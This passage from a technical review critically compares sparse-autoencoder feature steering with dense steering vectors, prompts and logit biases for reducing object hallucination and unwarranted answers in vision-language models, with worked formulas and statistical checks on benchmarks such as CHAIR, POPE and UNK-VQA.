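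They then added noise to images from POPE and watched how the features changed. The always-on features remained largely stable, while many image-specific ones dropped out of the top 20 as the model's errors increased. In one example, a camera feature's activation fell from 10.6 at 100 noise steps to 9.4 at 500 and 0.8 at 999. The model's description changed from a black Konica Minolta with a large lens to a colourful patterned object.

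CNS uses this sensitivity to noise. It encodes the clean image and a noisy copy, then moves each feature further in the direction from noisy to clean:

$$z_j' = z_j + \lambda \left(z_j - z_j^{\text{noisy}}\right)$$

The method sets the added term to zero for the ten always-on features, so they keep their clean activations, even though Lyu and colleagues call this step always-on neuron suppression. The decoder then turns the edited activations into image vectors for the projector. The best results came at about 500 noise steps and $\lambda = 1$.

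Suppose the picture of the partly hidden sheep has these activations:

| Feature | Clean image | Noisy copy | After CNS, $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture (always on) | 40 | 34 | 40 |
| Sheep | 12 | 9 | 15 |
| Dog (false) | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Snow (absent) | 0 | 3 | −3 |

CNS strengthens the sheep feature by a quarter and pushes away from snow, a feature that appeared only with noise. But it doubles the false dog feature, because noise removed that feature completely. CNS strengthens any feature that noise weakens, whether or not the feature is correct, and it corrects a false feature only if noise makes that feature stronger. This may happen often, since a blurred image of a kitchen may activate a refrigerator feature more strongly than a clear one, but the case studies use hand-picked features, so they don't show how often.

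### What happens when features are set to zero?

Lyu and colleagues conclude that image-specific features are the primary drivers of hallucinations. Their main evidence is an experiment on POPE's random questions, in which they set different groups of features to zero:

| Features set to zero | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.99% | 84.63% |
| Random, outside the top 20 | 84.65% | 84.31% |
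| Always-on | 85.08% | 84.68% |
| Image-specific | 57.36% | 63.08% |

The large drop, to 63.08%, is what we would expect from removing most of the image. The SAE represents each token with about 20 active features. If ten of an image's top 20 are always on and encode texture or colour, the other ten hold much of the SAE's information about the objects. Without them, the model has little evidence for answering the question.

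The random group is a poor comparison because most features outside the top 20 are already at zero, so setting them to zero changes almost nothing. A fairer control would be to remove equally active features unrelated to the object in the question. For a question about a cup, for example, the researchers could compare removing the cup feature with removing an equally active table feature.

Setting the image-specific features to zero mainly causes the model to miss objects that are present. As before, we can recover its answers from accuracy and F1. The share of present objects for which it answers yes falls from about 87% to 50%, while the share for absent objects rises from about 18% to 24%. In 3,000 questions, that makes about 560 additional missed objects and 86 additional false ones, so only about one in eight of the additional errors is an object hallucination.

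If the researchers replaced the encoder's vectors with the SAE's reconstruction here, as CNS does, the random row also approximates a run on the unedited reconstruction. It scores about the same as the untouched model, so dropping the reconstruction error probably doesn't explain CNS's gains on POPE. There is no equivalent result for captions.

### How much CNS improves the answers

Lyu and colleagues tested CNS on five models, sampling each word at random according to its probability. On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_S fell from 55.1 to 51.2 and CHAIR_I from 16.4 to 14.8. Both scores also improved on the other four models, though LLaVA-NeXT's CHAIR_S fell only from 30.2 to 29.2, a difference of five captions if they used the customary 500 images. Hua and colleagues measured standard deviations of about one to two points between runs on the same model, so this gain could easily be chance. Lyu and colleagues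 don't report the spread between runs, but improvement on all five models is harder to attribute to chance than any single result.

On AMBER, CNS reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with a hallucination from 36.4% to 34.7%. Coverage, the share of real objects that the model named, rose from 51.0% to 52.4%, so the model did not reduce its errors by naming fewer things. This evidence was missing for SSL and SAVE. Scores on four general benchmarks also improved slightly. The score on MM-Vet, which combines several visual skills, rose from 31.1 to 32.4, and accuracy on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their own photographs, rose from 50.00% to 50.92%. CNS adds one pass through the image encoder, which increased the average time per answer by 14%, from 3.19 to 3.64 seconds.

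POPE accuracy rose by about three points in every setting on LLaVA-1.5. On the random questions, most of the gain came from rejecting absent objects. The model wrongly affirmed about 13% of them, down from about 18%. On the adversarial questions, where the language prior is strongest, that share barely changed, from about 35% to 34%. Most of the gain there came from recognising more of the present objects, about 92% instead of 87%, which is a real benefit but not a reduction in hallucination.

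Random sampling also makes the POPE gains hard to interpret. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, point out that sampling is a poor way to answer yes/no questions. In one of their examples, LLaVA-1.5 gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2%. Greedy decoding always returns "no" in this case, but sampling returns "yes" 8.8% of the time. If steering raised the probability of "no" to 96%, it would cut the sampled errors by more than half without changing which answer is more probable.

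Yin and colleagues also measured the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding:

| POPE questions | Unsteered, sampling | CNS, sampling | Unsteered, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.63% | 87.76% | 87.1% |
| Popular | 81.33% | 84.70% | 85.8% |
| Adversarial | 75.87% | 79.16% | 83.6% |

The greedy scores come from a different study, so small differences mean little. But on adversarial questions, greedy decoding alone scores more than four points higher than CNS, and it needs no SAE or second image. CNS might still help when combined with greedy decoding, but without a test of that combination, we can't tell how much CNS corrects the model's preferred answers and how much it only makes the model more confident in them.

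The same problem probably affects captions less. In Yin and colleagues' tests, switching from sampling to greedy decoding lowered CHAIR_S only from 23.2 to 21.6.

### Does the method need the dictionary?

CNS edits individual features, but most of the method reduces to arithmetic on whole image vectors. Suppose we leave out always-on suppression. Because the decoder is a weighted sum, the edited vector is

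$$x' = b + \sum_j \left[z_j + \lambda\left(z_j - z_j^{\text{noisy}}\right)\right] d_j$$

If we group the terms, this becomes

$$x' = \hat{x} + \lambda\left(\hat{x} - \hat{x}_{\text{noisy}}\right)$$

where $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{x}_{\text{noisy}}$ are the SAE's reconstructions of the clean and noisy images. The individual features have disappeared from the formula. We could decode both images, subtract one result from the other, and get exactly the same edit without knowing what any feature represents.

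Lyu and colleagues tested this version when they measured the value of always-on suppression:

| Model | Unsteered CHAIR_S | CNS without always-on suppression | Full CNS | Share of the gain without suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.1 | 52.4 | 51.2 | 69% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.4 | 48.5 | 47.6 | 68% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.2 | 29.7 | 29.2 | 50% |
| Qwen-VL | 52.1 | 49.8 | 48.7 | 68% |
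| InstructBLIP | 57.4 | 53.6 | 52.2 | 73% |

At least half of the improvement in CHAIR_S comes from moving the whole reconstruction away from its noisy version. The rest depends on just ten of the dictionary's individual features, none of which represents an object.

The obvious control is to do the same with the encoder's original vectors, without an SAE:

$$x' = x + \lambda\left(x - x_{\text{noisy}}\right)$$

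Lyu and colleagues do not report this comparison in their paper's main text or appendices. The result could favor either edit, because the two are not identical. In the toy dictionary, with $k = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, a clean vector of $(1, 2)$ and a noisy one of $(1.1, 1.2)$ both activate only feature 3, at 2.2 and 1.62. CNS without suppression raises the feature to 2.78, which decodes to $(1.67, 2.22)$. The edit on the original vectors gives $(0.9, 2.8)$.

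In general, the version without an SAE adds two things that CNS leaves out, the reconstruction error of the clean image and $\lambda$ times the difference between the clean and noisy errors:

$$x + \lambda\left(x - x_{\text{noisy}}\right) = \hat{x} + \lambda\left(\hat{x} - \hat{x}_{\text{noisy}}\right) + \varepsilon + \lambda\left(\varepsilon - \varepsilon_{\text{noisy}}\right)$$

The SAE might help by filtering out random variation that would otherwise grow with $\lambda$, but it might also discard useful detail. Pach and colleagues' comparable SAE at layer 22 explained 76.6% of the variance in the encoder's summary tokens. The SAE may lose more in CNS, which trains it on ImageNet but runs it on COCO and on noisy images unlike either. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) notes that SAE reconstructions lose information, particularly for features outside the training distribution,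 and avoids replacing the model's activations with them. CNS could do the same by adding $\lambda(\hat{x} - \hat{x}_{\text{noisy}})$ to the original vector $x$. Comparing that version with the one that uses no SAE would show whether the SAE improves the direction of the edit.

A simpler encoder edit already works without an SAE. One of the three parts of SHIELD passes 32 images of pure noise through the encoder, averages the results, and subtracts this average from every image's vectors. When Huang and colleagues added it to the other two parts on LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR_S fell from 40.4 to 36.6. This 3.8-point drop nearly matches the 3.9 points from CNS, although the captions in SHIELD's test could be up to four times as long and the other parts had already removed many errors. SHIELD subtracts the same average from every image, whereas CNS compares each image with its own noisy copy, so SHIELD's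 test doesn't replace the missing control. But the result makes it plausible that moving image vectors away from noise reduces false objects with or without a dictionary. The control would need no training and only the second encoder pass that CNS already makes.

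## Do sparse features beat steering vectors, prompts and random directions?

Like CNS, SSL and SAVE have not been compared with plain steering vectors. Hua and colleagues compared SSL only with decoding methods, and Park and colleagues compared SAVE with dense methods that differ from it in much more than the steering direction. The closest comparison so far uses questions that a model should decline to answer. SAE features clearly beat random ones and narrowly beat a dense steering vector in that test, but a short prompt does better than the SAE features on two of the four test sets. None of the studies below includes an equally close comparison for object hallucination.

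### What has to stay the same

Researchers can compute a dense vector, the difference between two average activations, from the very examples that they use to select an SAE feature:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{correct}} - \bar{x}_{\text{hall}}$$

The SAE writes every activation as $x = b + \sum_j z_j d_j + \varepsilon$. If we put this into the difference, $b$ cancels:

$$v = \sum_j \left(\bar{z}_j^{\text{correct}} - \bar{z}_j^{\text{hall}}\right) d_j + \left(\bar{\varepsilon}_{\text{correct}} - \bar{\varepsilon}_{\text{hall}}\right)$$

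So the dense vector contains the decoder direction of every feature that differs on average between the two groups. An SAE method uses only one or a few of these directions.

Whether steering with a single SAE feature works better than using the dense vector depends on what the vector's other features represent. Suppose correct mentions raise a "visible object" feature by 3 and a second feature by 2, and the two directions are at right angles. A push of length 10 along the dense vector then moves the activation 8.3 along the first direction and 5.5 along the second. Leaving out the second feature removes a side effect if that feature only indicates that the word comes early in the caption, but it loses useful signal if the dictionary has split one concept across both features.

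Only an experiment can show which of these cases holds. A fair experiment needs to use the same layer, tokens, step size and labelled examples for both directions. It also needs to search equally widely for each direction's best strength, using images outside the benchmark.

Steering a random feature at the same strength shows how much any disturbance of that size changes the output. Comparing against a prompt that asks the model to mention only what it can see shows whether editing activations helps enough to justify the extra effort.

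### SAVE against VTI and VISTA

Park and colleagues re-ran two dense methods, VTI and VISTA, on the models they used for SAVE. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *REVIS*, give VTI's formula for the language model:

$$h'_l = h_l + \alpha v_l, \qquad v_l = \text{mean}\left(h_l^{\text{true}} - h_l^{\text{hall}}\right)$$

Here $h_l^{\text{true}}$ and $h_l^{\text{hall}}$ are layer $l$'s activations on a true and a hallucinated description of the same image. VTI adds these vectors at every layer and also steers the image encoder. VISTA computes a new vector for each image from the difference between activations with and without the image tokens. The comparison also includes Devils, which changes the attention of selected heads.

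| Method | LLaVA-1.6 CHAIR_S | LLaVA-1.6 CHAIR_I | LLaVA-NeXT CHAIR_S | LLaVA-NeXT CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 31.2 | 7.9 | 34.2 | 9.0 |
| VTI | 29.4 | 5.8 | 32.8 | 5.4 |
| VISTA | 26.8 | 11.3 | 33.4 | 8.3 |
| Devils | 36.0 | 9.8 | 21.4 | 7.0 |
| SAVE | 21.4 | 5.4 | 28.0 | 7.0 |

On LLaVA-1.6, SAVE scores best on both measures. On LLaVA-NeXT, VTI has the lowest CHAIR_I and Devils has the lowest CHAIR_S, but the captions with Devils are less than a third as long as the unsteered ones.

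VTI's two scores on LLaVA-NeXT differ so much partly because of caption length. In Park and colleagues' comparison of running costs, VTI generated 248 tokens and SAVE 174. Because its captions are longer, VTI can produce more captions with at least one false object even though a smaller share of the objects it names are false. On this model, VTI is the better choice for someone who cares most about whether each named object is really there, while SAVE is better for someone who wants whole captions without errors.

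VISTA shows the opposite pattern on LLaVA-1.6. It produces fewer faulty captions than the unsteered model, so it would look like an improvement on CHAIR_S alone, but a larger share of the objects it mentions are false. If every faulty caption contained one false object, the unsteered captions would mention about $156/0.079 \approx 1{,}975$ objects and VISTA's about $134/0.113 \approx 1{,}186$. So either VISTA's captions name far fewer objects, or its faulty captions contain more false objects each.

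POPE separates the methods less. On LLaVA-1.6, average F1 is 88.4 for VTI, 89.3 for VISTA and 89.7 for SAVE, against 89.4 without steering.

Such comparisons could mislead if researchers run the competing methods badly. Park and colleagues also re-ran VCD and DeCo, two decoding methods designed to reduce hallucination, and each increased CHAIR_S on both LLaVA models. But VCD also increased CHAIR_S when Hua and colleagues tested it on LLaVA-NeXT. Wu and colleagues ran VTI on the Mistral-based model that Park and colleagues call LLaVA-1.6, and CHAIR_S fell from 30.0 to 29.0, close to Park and colleagues' drop from 31.2 to 29.4. So the weak result for VTI, at least, does not look like a mistake in the re-run.

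We can't tell from this comparison whether the sparse direction is responsible for SAVE's lead. VTI changes every layer and the image encoder, using differences between captions, while SAVE changes the query tokens at one layer, using answers to yes/no questions. SAVE might win because it steers in a better place or learns from better examples. To isolate the effect of the dictionary, Park and colleagues could compute the difference between the model's average activations on correct and wrong answers in their data, then add it to the same query tokens at layer 24.

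SAVE's control with random features is more informative. At the CHAIR setting on LLaVA-1.6, strengthening the visual understanding feature gave a CHAIR_S of 21.4, and strengthening the hallucination feature gave 38.0. The average for five random features fell between the two. Steering along an arbitrary dictionary direction therefore does not produce SAVE's improvement, though a feature that only makes the model more cautious might also pass this test.

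### How much could be chance?

Each CHAIR_S score is a percentage of a few hundred captions, so it would change somewhat with a different set of images. For SAVE on LLaVA-NeXT, the score fell from 34.2% to 28.0% on 500 images. If the two sets of captions came from separate random samples, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.342 \times 0.658}{500} + \frac{0.280 \times 0.720}{500}} \approx 0.029$$

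or 2.9 percentage points. The drop of 6.2 points is about 2.1 standard errors, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 12 points. An effect of zero is unlikely, but a small one is quite possible. The same calculation gives the following for SAVE's rivals:

| Comparison | CHAIR_S | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| SAVE and VTI, LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4 and 29.4 | 2.9 |
| SAVE and VISTA, LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4 and 26.8 | 2.0 |
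| SAVE and VTI, LLaVA-NeXT | 28.0 and 32.8 | 1.7 |
| SAVE and VISTA, LLaVA-NeXT | 28.0 and 33.4 | 1.9 |
| Devils and SAVE, LLaVA-NeXT | 21.4 and 28.0 | 2.4 |

These figures are probably too pessimistic, because both methods describe the same images. Some photographs are hard for every method, and a paired test removes that shared variation. It counts the captions that only one of the methods gets wrong. If steering removes the errors from $m$ captions and introduces errors into $n$ others, the difference in standard errors is approximately

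$$\frac{m - n}{\sqrt{m + n}}$$

For SAVE on LLaVA-NeXT, $m - n$ is 31. If 60 captions were repaired and 29 spoiled, the paired result would be 3.3. If 120 were repaired and 89 spoiled, it would be 2.1, no better than the unpaired figure. We can't tell from the published scores which case is closer to the truth. Park and colleagues ran a paired test only for SAVE against the unsteered LLaVA-1.6, so we have no paired test of SAVE against a dense method.

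Repeated measurements confirm that the choice of images affects CHAIR_S scores. *Seeing It or Not?* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a CHAIR_S of 20.4 ± 2.8 for short captions by LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding returns the same caption for the same image and prompt, so this spread must come mainly from using different images. A lead of two or three points on a single set of images is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

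### Choosing the best setting on the test images

Standard errors are also reliable only if researchers fixed the method before looking at the scores. Park and colleagues tried 12 combinations of layer and strength on LLaVA-1.6. Three of them corrupted the captions, and they reported the best of the other nine as their main result.

Choosing the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate how well a method works. A CHAIR_S of about 31% on 500 captions has a standard error of 2.1 points. If nine settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the lowest score would be too low by about 1.5 standard errors on average, or about 3 points. The real bias is probably smaller, since all nine settings share the same images. This bias can't explain SAVE's drop of 9.8 points, and two settings at earlier layers scored almost as well as the chosen one. But it could explain part of the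 5.4-point lead over VISTA, especially if VISTA ran at a single default setting. Park and colleagues don't describe a similar search for the other methods.

### A closer test, on questions without an answer

In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) chose their method's settings on separate validation questions and compared the method with most of the missing baselines. But they had a different aim, which was to make LLaVA-1.6 decline questions that can't be answered from the image, such as questions about an absent object. They used Rajaram and colleagues' SAEs, which have 32,768 features per layer.

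To find the features, they turned questions about photographs from the GQA dataset into multiple-choice questions with "Unanswerable" as one option. They left 5,000 answerable and made another 20,000 unanswerable by pairing the question with a different image, asking about an absent object, adding a false premise, or removing the right answer from the options. They kept only the questions that the unsteered model handled correctly, then looked for features whose average activation differed most between the questions the model declined and those it answered. At layer 24, the best single feature separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.998.

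The same caution applies to that number as to SAVE's 0.93. After the filtering, the model declines every unanswerable question and answers every answerable one, so the feature could represent the decision to decline, the missing evidence, or both.

Dr. No takes the top three "abstention" features $A$ and the top three "commitment" features $C$, scales each decoder direction to length one, and combines them:

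$$v = \alpha \left( \sum_{j \in A} \frac{d_j}{\|d_j\|} - \sum_{j \in C} \frac{d_j}{\|d_j\|} \right)$$

It adds $g \, v$ to all prompt tokens, including the image tokens, but not to generated tokens. The gate $g$ lies between 0 and 1. It is large when the abstention features are already active on the question, so the steering is weak when the model is confident.

The researchers used two benchmarks. UNK-VQA mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, and its main score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracies on the two kinds, so it is low if either accuracy is low. MM-UPD pairs every solvable question with an unsolvable version, and a pair counts as correct only if the model gets both right. The unsolvable version leaves the correct answer out of the options, has options that don't fit the question, or shows an unrelated image.

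| Method | UNK-VQA answerable | UNK-VQA unanswerable | Harmonic mean | MM-UPD missing option | MM-UPD unfitting options | MM-UPD unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 37.5 | 33.2 | 35.2 | 24.6 | 37.2 | 53.4 |
| Abstention prompt | 6.1 | 93.8 | 11.5 | 37.7 | 50.5 | 52.3 |
| Logit bias | 31.2 | 43.3 | 36.3 | 37.5 | 43.5 | 39.6 |
| Dense steering | 33.1 | 45.2 | 38.2 | 25.9 | 40.0 | 54.8 |
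| Dr. No | 31.5 | 50.3 | 38.7 | 30.2 | 45.5 | 57.6 |
| Dr. No with the prompt | 4.0 | 95.8 | 7.6 | 39.5 | 55.5 | 52.5 |

Steering with random features had almost no effect. Without steering, the harmonic mean was 35.2 and the average over the three MM-UPD sets was 38.4. With random features, they were 35.6 and 38.1. The selected features raised them to 38.7 and 44.4. Repeating the whole search with three random seeds produced the same top five features each time. Strengthening the abstention features alone gave 38.2 on UNK-VQA, and suppressing the commitment features alone gave 36.3. Doing both was slightly better than doing either, whereas adding a second direction in SAVE's caption test made results worse.

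#### Against a dense vector

On UNK-VQA, Dr. No scores only half a point higher than dense steering. Its 95% interval, 38.0 to 39.5, includes the dense score of 38.2. Hasanov and colleagues give no interval for dense steering or for the difference between the two methods.

Their results at different strengths are more revealing than the two best scores:

| Method and strength | Answerable | Unanswerable |
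|---|---|---|
| Dense, $\alpha = 3$ | 33.1 | 45.2 |
| SAE features, $\alpha = 3$ | 33.4 | 44.8 |
| Dense, $\alpha = 4$ | 27.5 | 50.6 |
| SAE features, $\alpha = 5$ | 31.5 | 50.3 |

The SAE version and the dense vector perform nearly identically when the model declines about 45% of the unanswerable questions. With steering strong enough to raise that to about 50%, the SAE version is four points more accurate on the answerable ones. This is the best evidence in these studies that a dictionary improves the steering direction itself, perhaps because a stronger push along the dense vector also amplifies the unrelated terms in it.

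But the gate could produce the same pattern, since it protects answerable questions from strong steering. Hasanov and colleagues say that dense steering uses the same formula for $v$, but not explicitly whether it also uses the gate. They also don't explain how they computed the dense direction. If they gated only the SAE version, the four points might have nothing to do with sparsity.

On MM-UPD, Dr. No has a larger lead over the dense vector, with an average score of 44.4 against about 40.2, but the comparison is less fair to the dense vector. Dr. No works best on this benchmark at layer 16. The lowest dense steering strength tested at that layer, $\alpha = 1$, lowered accuracy on answerable UNK-VQA questions from 37.5% to 22.1%, and $\alpha = 5$ lowered it to 0.1%. The useful strengths at layer 16 are probably below 1, which the researchers did not test. Even at this excessive strength,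 dense steering scored 34.0 on the pairs with a missing option, above Dr. No's 30.2.

#### Against a logit bias and a prompt

The logit bias, the simplest intervention in the comparison, adds a fixed number to the model's score for the "Unanswerable" option just before the model picks an answer. Its harmonic mean on UNK-VQA is 36.3 with a bias of 1 and 38.0 with a bias of 2, the latter within a point of Dr. No. We shouldn't choose the better value after seeing the test scores, but Hasanov and colleagues did use validation questions to choose a separate layer and strength for Dr. No on each benchmark. If they had tuned the bias the same way, it might have come close on UNK-VQA. On MM-UPD, the bias trails Dr. No at every value in the published sweep, with a best average of 41.4 against 44.4.

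The abstention prompt tells the model to reply "unanswerable" if the image doesn't support an answer, and not to guess. On UNK-VQA, the model then declines nearly every question and answers only 6.1% of the answerable ones correctly. On MM-UPD, the same prompt averages 46.8 and beats Dr. No. Dr. No does better only on the set with unrelated images, while the prompt leads by 7.5 points with a missing option and by 5.0 with unfitting options. The paper's text incorrectly claims that Dr. No improves on the prompt in all three sets.

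Combining steering with prompting gives the best average on MM-UPD, 49.2, although its interval (46.5 to 51.5) overlaps with that of prompting alone (45.8 to 50.4). A method that rejects answers to which the model gave a low probability averages 48.1 without steering.

Dr. No had a much larger tuning budget than the methods it was compared with. Its grid contains 216 combinations of layer, number of features, strength, mode and gate. The published sweeps cover ten settings for dense steering and eight for the logit bias, and the prompt has only one wording. A milder wording might have avoided the collapse on UNK-VQA. The prompt's effect also depends on the model. On the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B, the same prompt raised the UNK-VQA score only from 19.5 to 23.7, while Dr. No reached 39.6 and also beat the prompt on all three MM-UPD sets. Hasanov and colleagues report no dense steering results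 for that model.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to captions. Declining is a single choice, so one direction, or even one number, can control it, but avoiding false objects in a caption requires a separate decision for each object.

### Dense vectors that separate visual information from guessing

Dense steering has improved since VTI, and the newer methods try to solve the same problem that others use an SAE for, which is that one direction mixes several things. REVIS, by Wu and colleagues, removes an unwanted component by projection. They call it sparse because it changes one layer and only some of the tokens, but it uses no dictionary.

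They begin with a vector for visual information. They feed the model a correct caption, once with the image and once without, and subtract the average activations:

$$v_{\text{raw}} = \bar{h}_{\text{true, image}} - \bar{h}_{\text{true, no image}}$$

A second vector represents guessing. It compares a hallucinated caption with a refusal such as "I don't see any image here", both without an image:

$$v_{\text{prior}} = \bar{h}_{\text{hall, no image}} - \bar{h}_{\text{refusal, no image}}$$

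In deep layers the two vectors point in similar directions, so steering along the first also strengthens the second. REVIS therefore subtracts the part that they share:

$$v = v_{\text{raw}} - \frac{v_{\text{raw}} \cdot v_{\text{prior}}}{\|v_{\text{prior}}\|^2} \, v_{\text{prior}}$$

With $v_{\text{raw}} = (4, 2)$ and $v_{\text{prior}} = (1, 1)$, the fraction is 3 and the result is $(1, -1)$, which is perpendicular to $v_{\text{prior}}$. In this example, the subtraction removes most of the original vector.

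When Wu and colleagues steered with $v_{\text{raw}}$, the output deteriorated above a strength of 0.5. At about 0.7 the model produced empty or endlessly repeating text, and CHAIR fell to zero because such text mentions no objects. The projected vector allowed much stronger steering. If one subtraction can remove a harmful component, an SAE method has to beat the projected vector, not just the raw average.

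REVIS also measures the cosine between each token's activation and $v$, and steers only if the value is unusually low compared with those for correct answers. Without this threshold, LLaVA-1.5 kept repeating the word "until". The threshold lowered CHAIR_S from 34.0 to 26.0 on the Mistral-based LLaVA-NeXT but made no difference on Qwen2.5-VL. SSL and SAVE have no such check, so comparing them with REVIS would test the timing of steering as well as its direction.

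The headline results are less certain than they look, because Wu and colleagues used only 100 images for CHAIR. On Qwen2.5-VL, CHAIR_S fell from 31 to 25, which is about one standard error if we treat the samples as independent, and CHAIR_I rose slightly from 8.1 to 8.2. On LLaVA-1.5, the fall from 54 to 30 is about 3.5 standard errors and much more convincing. The scores at different strengths on Qwen2.5-VL also show how noisy the measure is:

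| Strength | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR_S | 27 | 26 | 29 | 25 | 30 | 29 |

The numbers go up and down without a clear trend, but Wu and colleagues read them as a smooth curve with its best value at 1.6, the setting they use for the main result. The mean of the numbers is 27.7, which would be an improvement of 3.3 points instead of 6.

On POPE, REVIS has the highest accuracy of all the methods tested on Qwen2.5-VL. We again used the published figures to calculate how often the model answers "yes". On adversarial questions, the model makes fewer mistakes overall with REVIS, but it hallucinates more. It says "yes" to about 86% of present objects, up from about 80%, and to about 11% of absent objects, up from about 6%.

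REVIS and SAVE can be compared indirectly, because both groups tested the same Mistral-based model:

| Method | CHAIR_S, Park and colleagues, 500 images | CHAIR_S, Wu and colleagues, 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 31.2 | 30.0 |
| VTI | 29.4 | 29.0 |
| REVIS | not tested | 26.0 |
| SAVE | 21.4 | not tested |

SAVE's score is 4.6 points lower, but with 100 images the standard error of REVIS's score alone is 4.4 points. The sparse feature may be better than the best dense vector on this model, but the evidence so far is too weak to distinguish them.

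VTI did more harm than REVIS in other tests. On Qwen2.5-VL, VTI lowered CHAIR_S from 14 to 9 with a 64-token caption limit but raised it from 31 to 35 with a 512-token limit. The score on MM-Vet, which tests combined visual skills, fell from 70.2 to 56.4 with VTI and rose to 72.2 with REVIS. Dense steering methods can therefore have very different effects, and a method that beats VTI may not beat the others.

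### Which tokens should a dense vector average over?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Where It Matters*, identify another weakness of simple averages. They had LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL write answers, then measured how much the image changed the probability of each token:

$$\Delta_t = \log p(y_t \mid \text{image}) - \log p(y_t \mid \text{no image})$$

Both terms depend on the same question and preceding words. For most tokens, $\Delta_t$ was close to zero, and a small fraction accounted for much of the total. We would expect this, since the model needs the picture to choose "dog" but hardly needs it to choose "the".

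Averaging over the whole answer therefore weakens the signal. Suppose only a share $q$ of the tokens depends on the image, and all of those shift by the same vector $v_\star$. The average difference is then only $q \, v_\star$. We could divide by $q$ to restore the length, but this also magnifies the noise from the other tokens. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$ per token and $T$ tokens, the variances are

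$$\underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{q^2 T}}_{\text{all tokens, rescaled}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{q T}}_{\text{image-dependent tokens only}}$$

so the average over all tokens is $1/q$ times as noisy in variance. If 10 tokens in a caption of 200 depend on the image, that is a factor of 20.

Zhang and colleagues' method, TLVS, compares the most and least image-dependent tokens instead. It scales their activations to length one, finds the difference between the two groups' averages in each example, and uses the main direction of these differences across examples as the steering vector. An optional step refines the vector with answers in which people have corrected the hallucinations. While the model writes, TLVS adjusts the steering strength at every token according to how much the image changes the next-word probabilities. The researchers report consistent improvements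 over earlier steering methods on five benchmarks, including POPE, CHAIR and AMBER.

The SAE methods SSL and SAVE select informative token positions. SSL finds its features on object words, and SAVE finds its feature on answers to questions about objects. If such a method beats a dense vector averaged over whole captions, the choice of tokens could explain the better result. A dense vector computed from SSL's 1,784 object words would not have this disadvantage.

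Chen and colleagues choose tokens in a similar way for their method VaLSe, but use them to edit the image. They find the words that depend most on the image, trace which patches contributed to them, and mask patches that contributed little. The steering vector is the main direction of the difference between activations on the masked and original images, and VaLSe adds it at each layer. Like REVIS and TLVS, VaLSe is meant to isolate visual evidence without training a dictionary.

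### Comparisons based on text

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering text-only language models, compared SAE features with a wider range of methods. Prompting steered the models best, and the SAE features were not competitive. Arad and colleagues proposed their output score partly in response to this result. They argue that SAE steering becomes competitive with supervised methods once researchers discard features with low output scores. SSL and SAVE don't filter features this way, so their results might understate what SAEs can do.

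Gan and colleagues extended the comparison to vision-language models in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). They took directions from the text-only model inside each vision-language model, using SAE features, differences of averages and linear probes. They emphasise the dense difference of averages, which improved answers about spatial relations and counting and did better than prompting. These tasks test different skills from avoiding false objects, but the results show that a dense vector computed without images can improve visual answers.

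## Do the features carry over to other layers, models and dictionaries?

Training an SAE takes far more compute than steering with one, so it would be useful if a direction found in one model also worked in others. Hua and colleagues claim that SSL's directions do. The two they found in LLaVA-NeXT reduced hallucinated objects in LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP about as much as in LLaVA-NeXT. But they didn't test whether random vectors would do the same, and there are good reasons to doubt that the directions keep their meaning in another model. Park and colleagues make a weaker claim for SAVE, which searches for a new feature in every model and at every layer.

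### Other layers of the same model

SSL takes its directions from layer 25 of LLaVA-NeXT and applies them at layer 16. Within one model this has a reasonable basis, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. If we add a unit vector $u$ at layer 16, it is still part of the sum at layer 25:

$$x_{25}' = x_{25} + \gamma \|x_{16}\| \, u + \text{changes in the updates of layers 17 to 25}$$

Unless those changes cancel it, the direction reaches the layer where the researchers found it. We could check this by passing the steered layer 25 activations through the SAE and seeing whether the faithful feature is more active. Hua and colleagues steered LLaVA-NeXT at one layer at a time with $\gamma = 0.8$. The middle layers worked best, with the lowest score at layer 15.

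Park and colleagues instead use a separate SAE for each of five layers and search each dictionary for its own visual understanding feature. For each layer, the table shows the strength that gave the lowest CHAIR_S. The strength is a step size for LLaVA-1.6 and a clamped value for Qwen2-VL.

| Layer | LLaVA-1.6: strength | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Qwen2-VL: strength | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
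| Unsteered | – | 31.2 | 7.9 | – | 40.0 | 7.2 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 23.8 | 6.1 | 1.5 | 17.8 | 5.1 |
| 12 | 3 | 21.6 | 6.0 | 3 | 23.0 | 6.5 |
| 16 | 3 | 26.6 | 6.8 | 5 | 26.8 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 15 | 29.0 | 10.3 | 10 | 23.6 | 6.3 |
| 24 | 15 | 21.4 | 5.4 | 5 | 20.8 | 8.0 |

They conclude that early and late layers respond better to steering than middle ones. Steering failed most clearly at layer 20 of LLaVA-1.6. At strengths of 5 and 10, CHAIR_S was 31.6 and 33.0, both worse than without steering. At 15 it fell to 29.0, but a larger share of the objects named in the captions were hallucinated.

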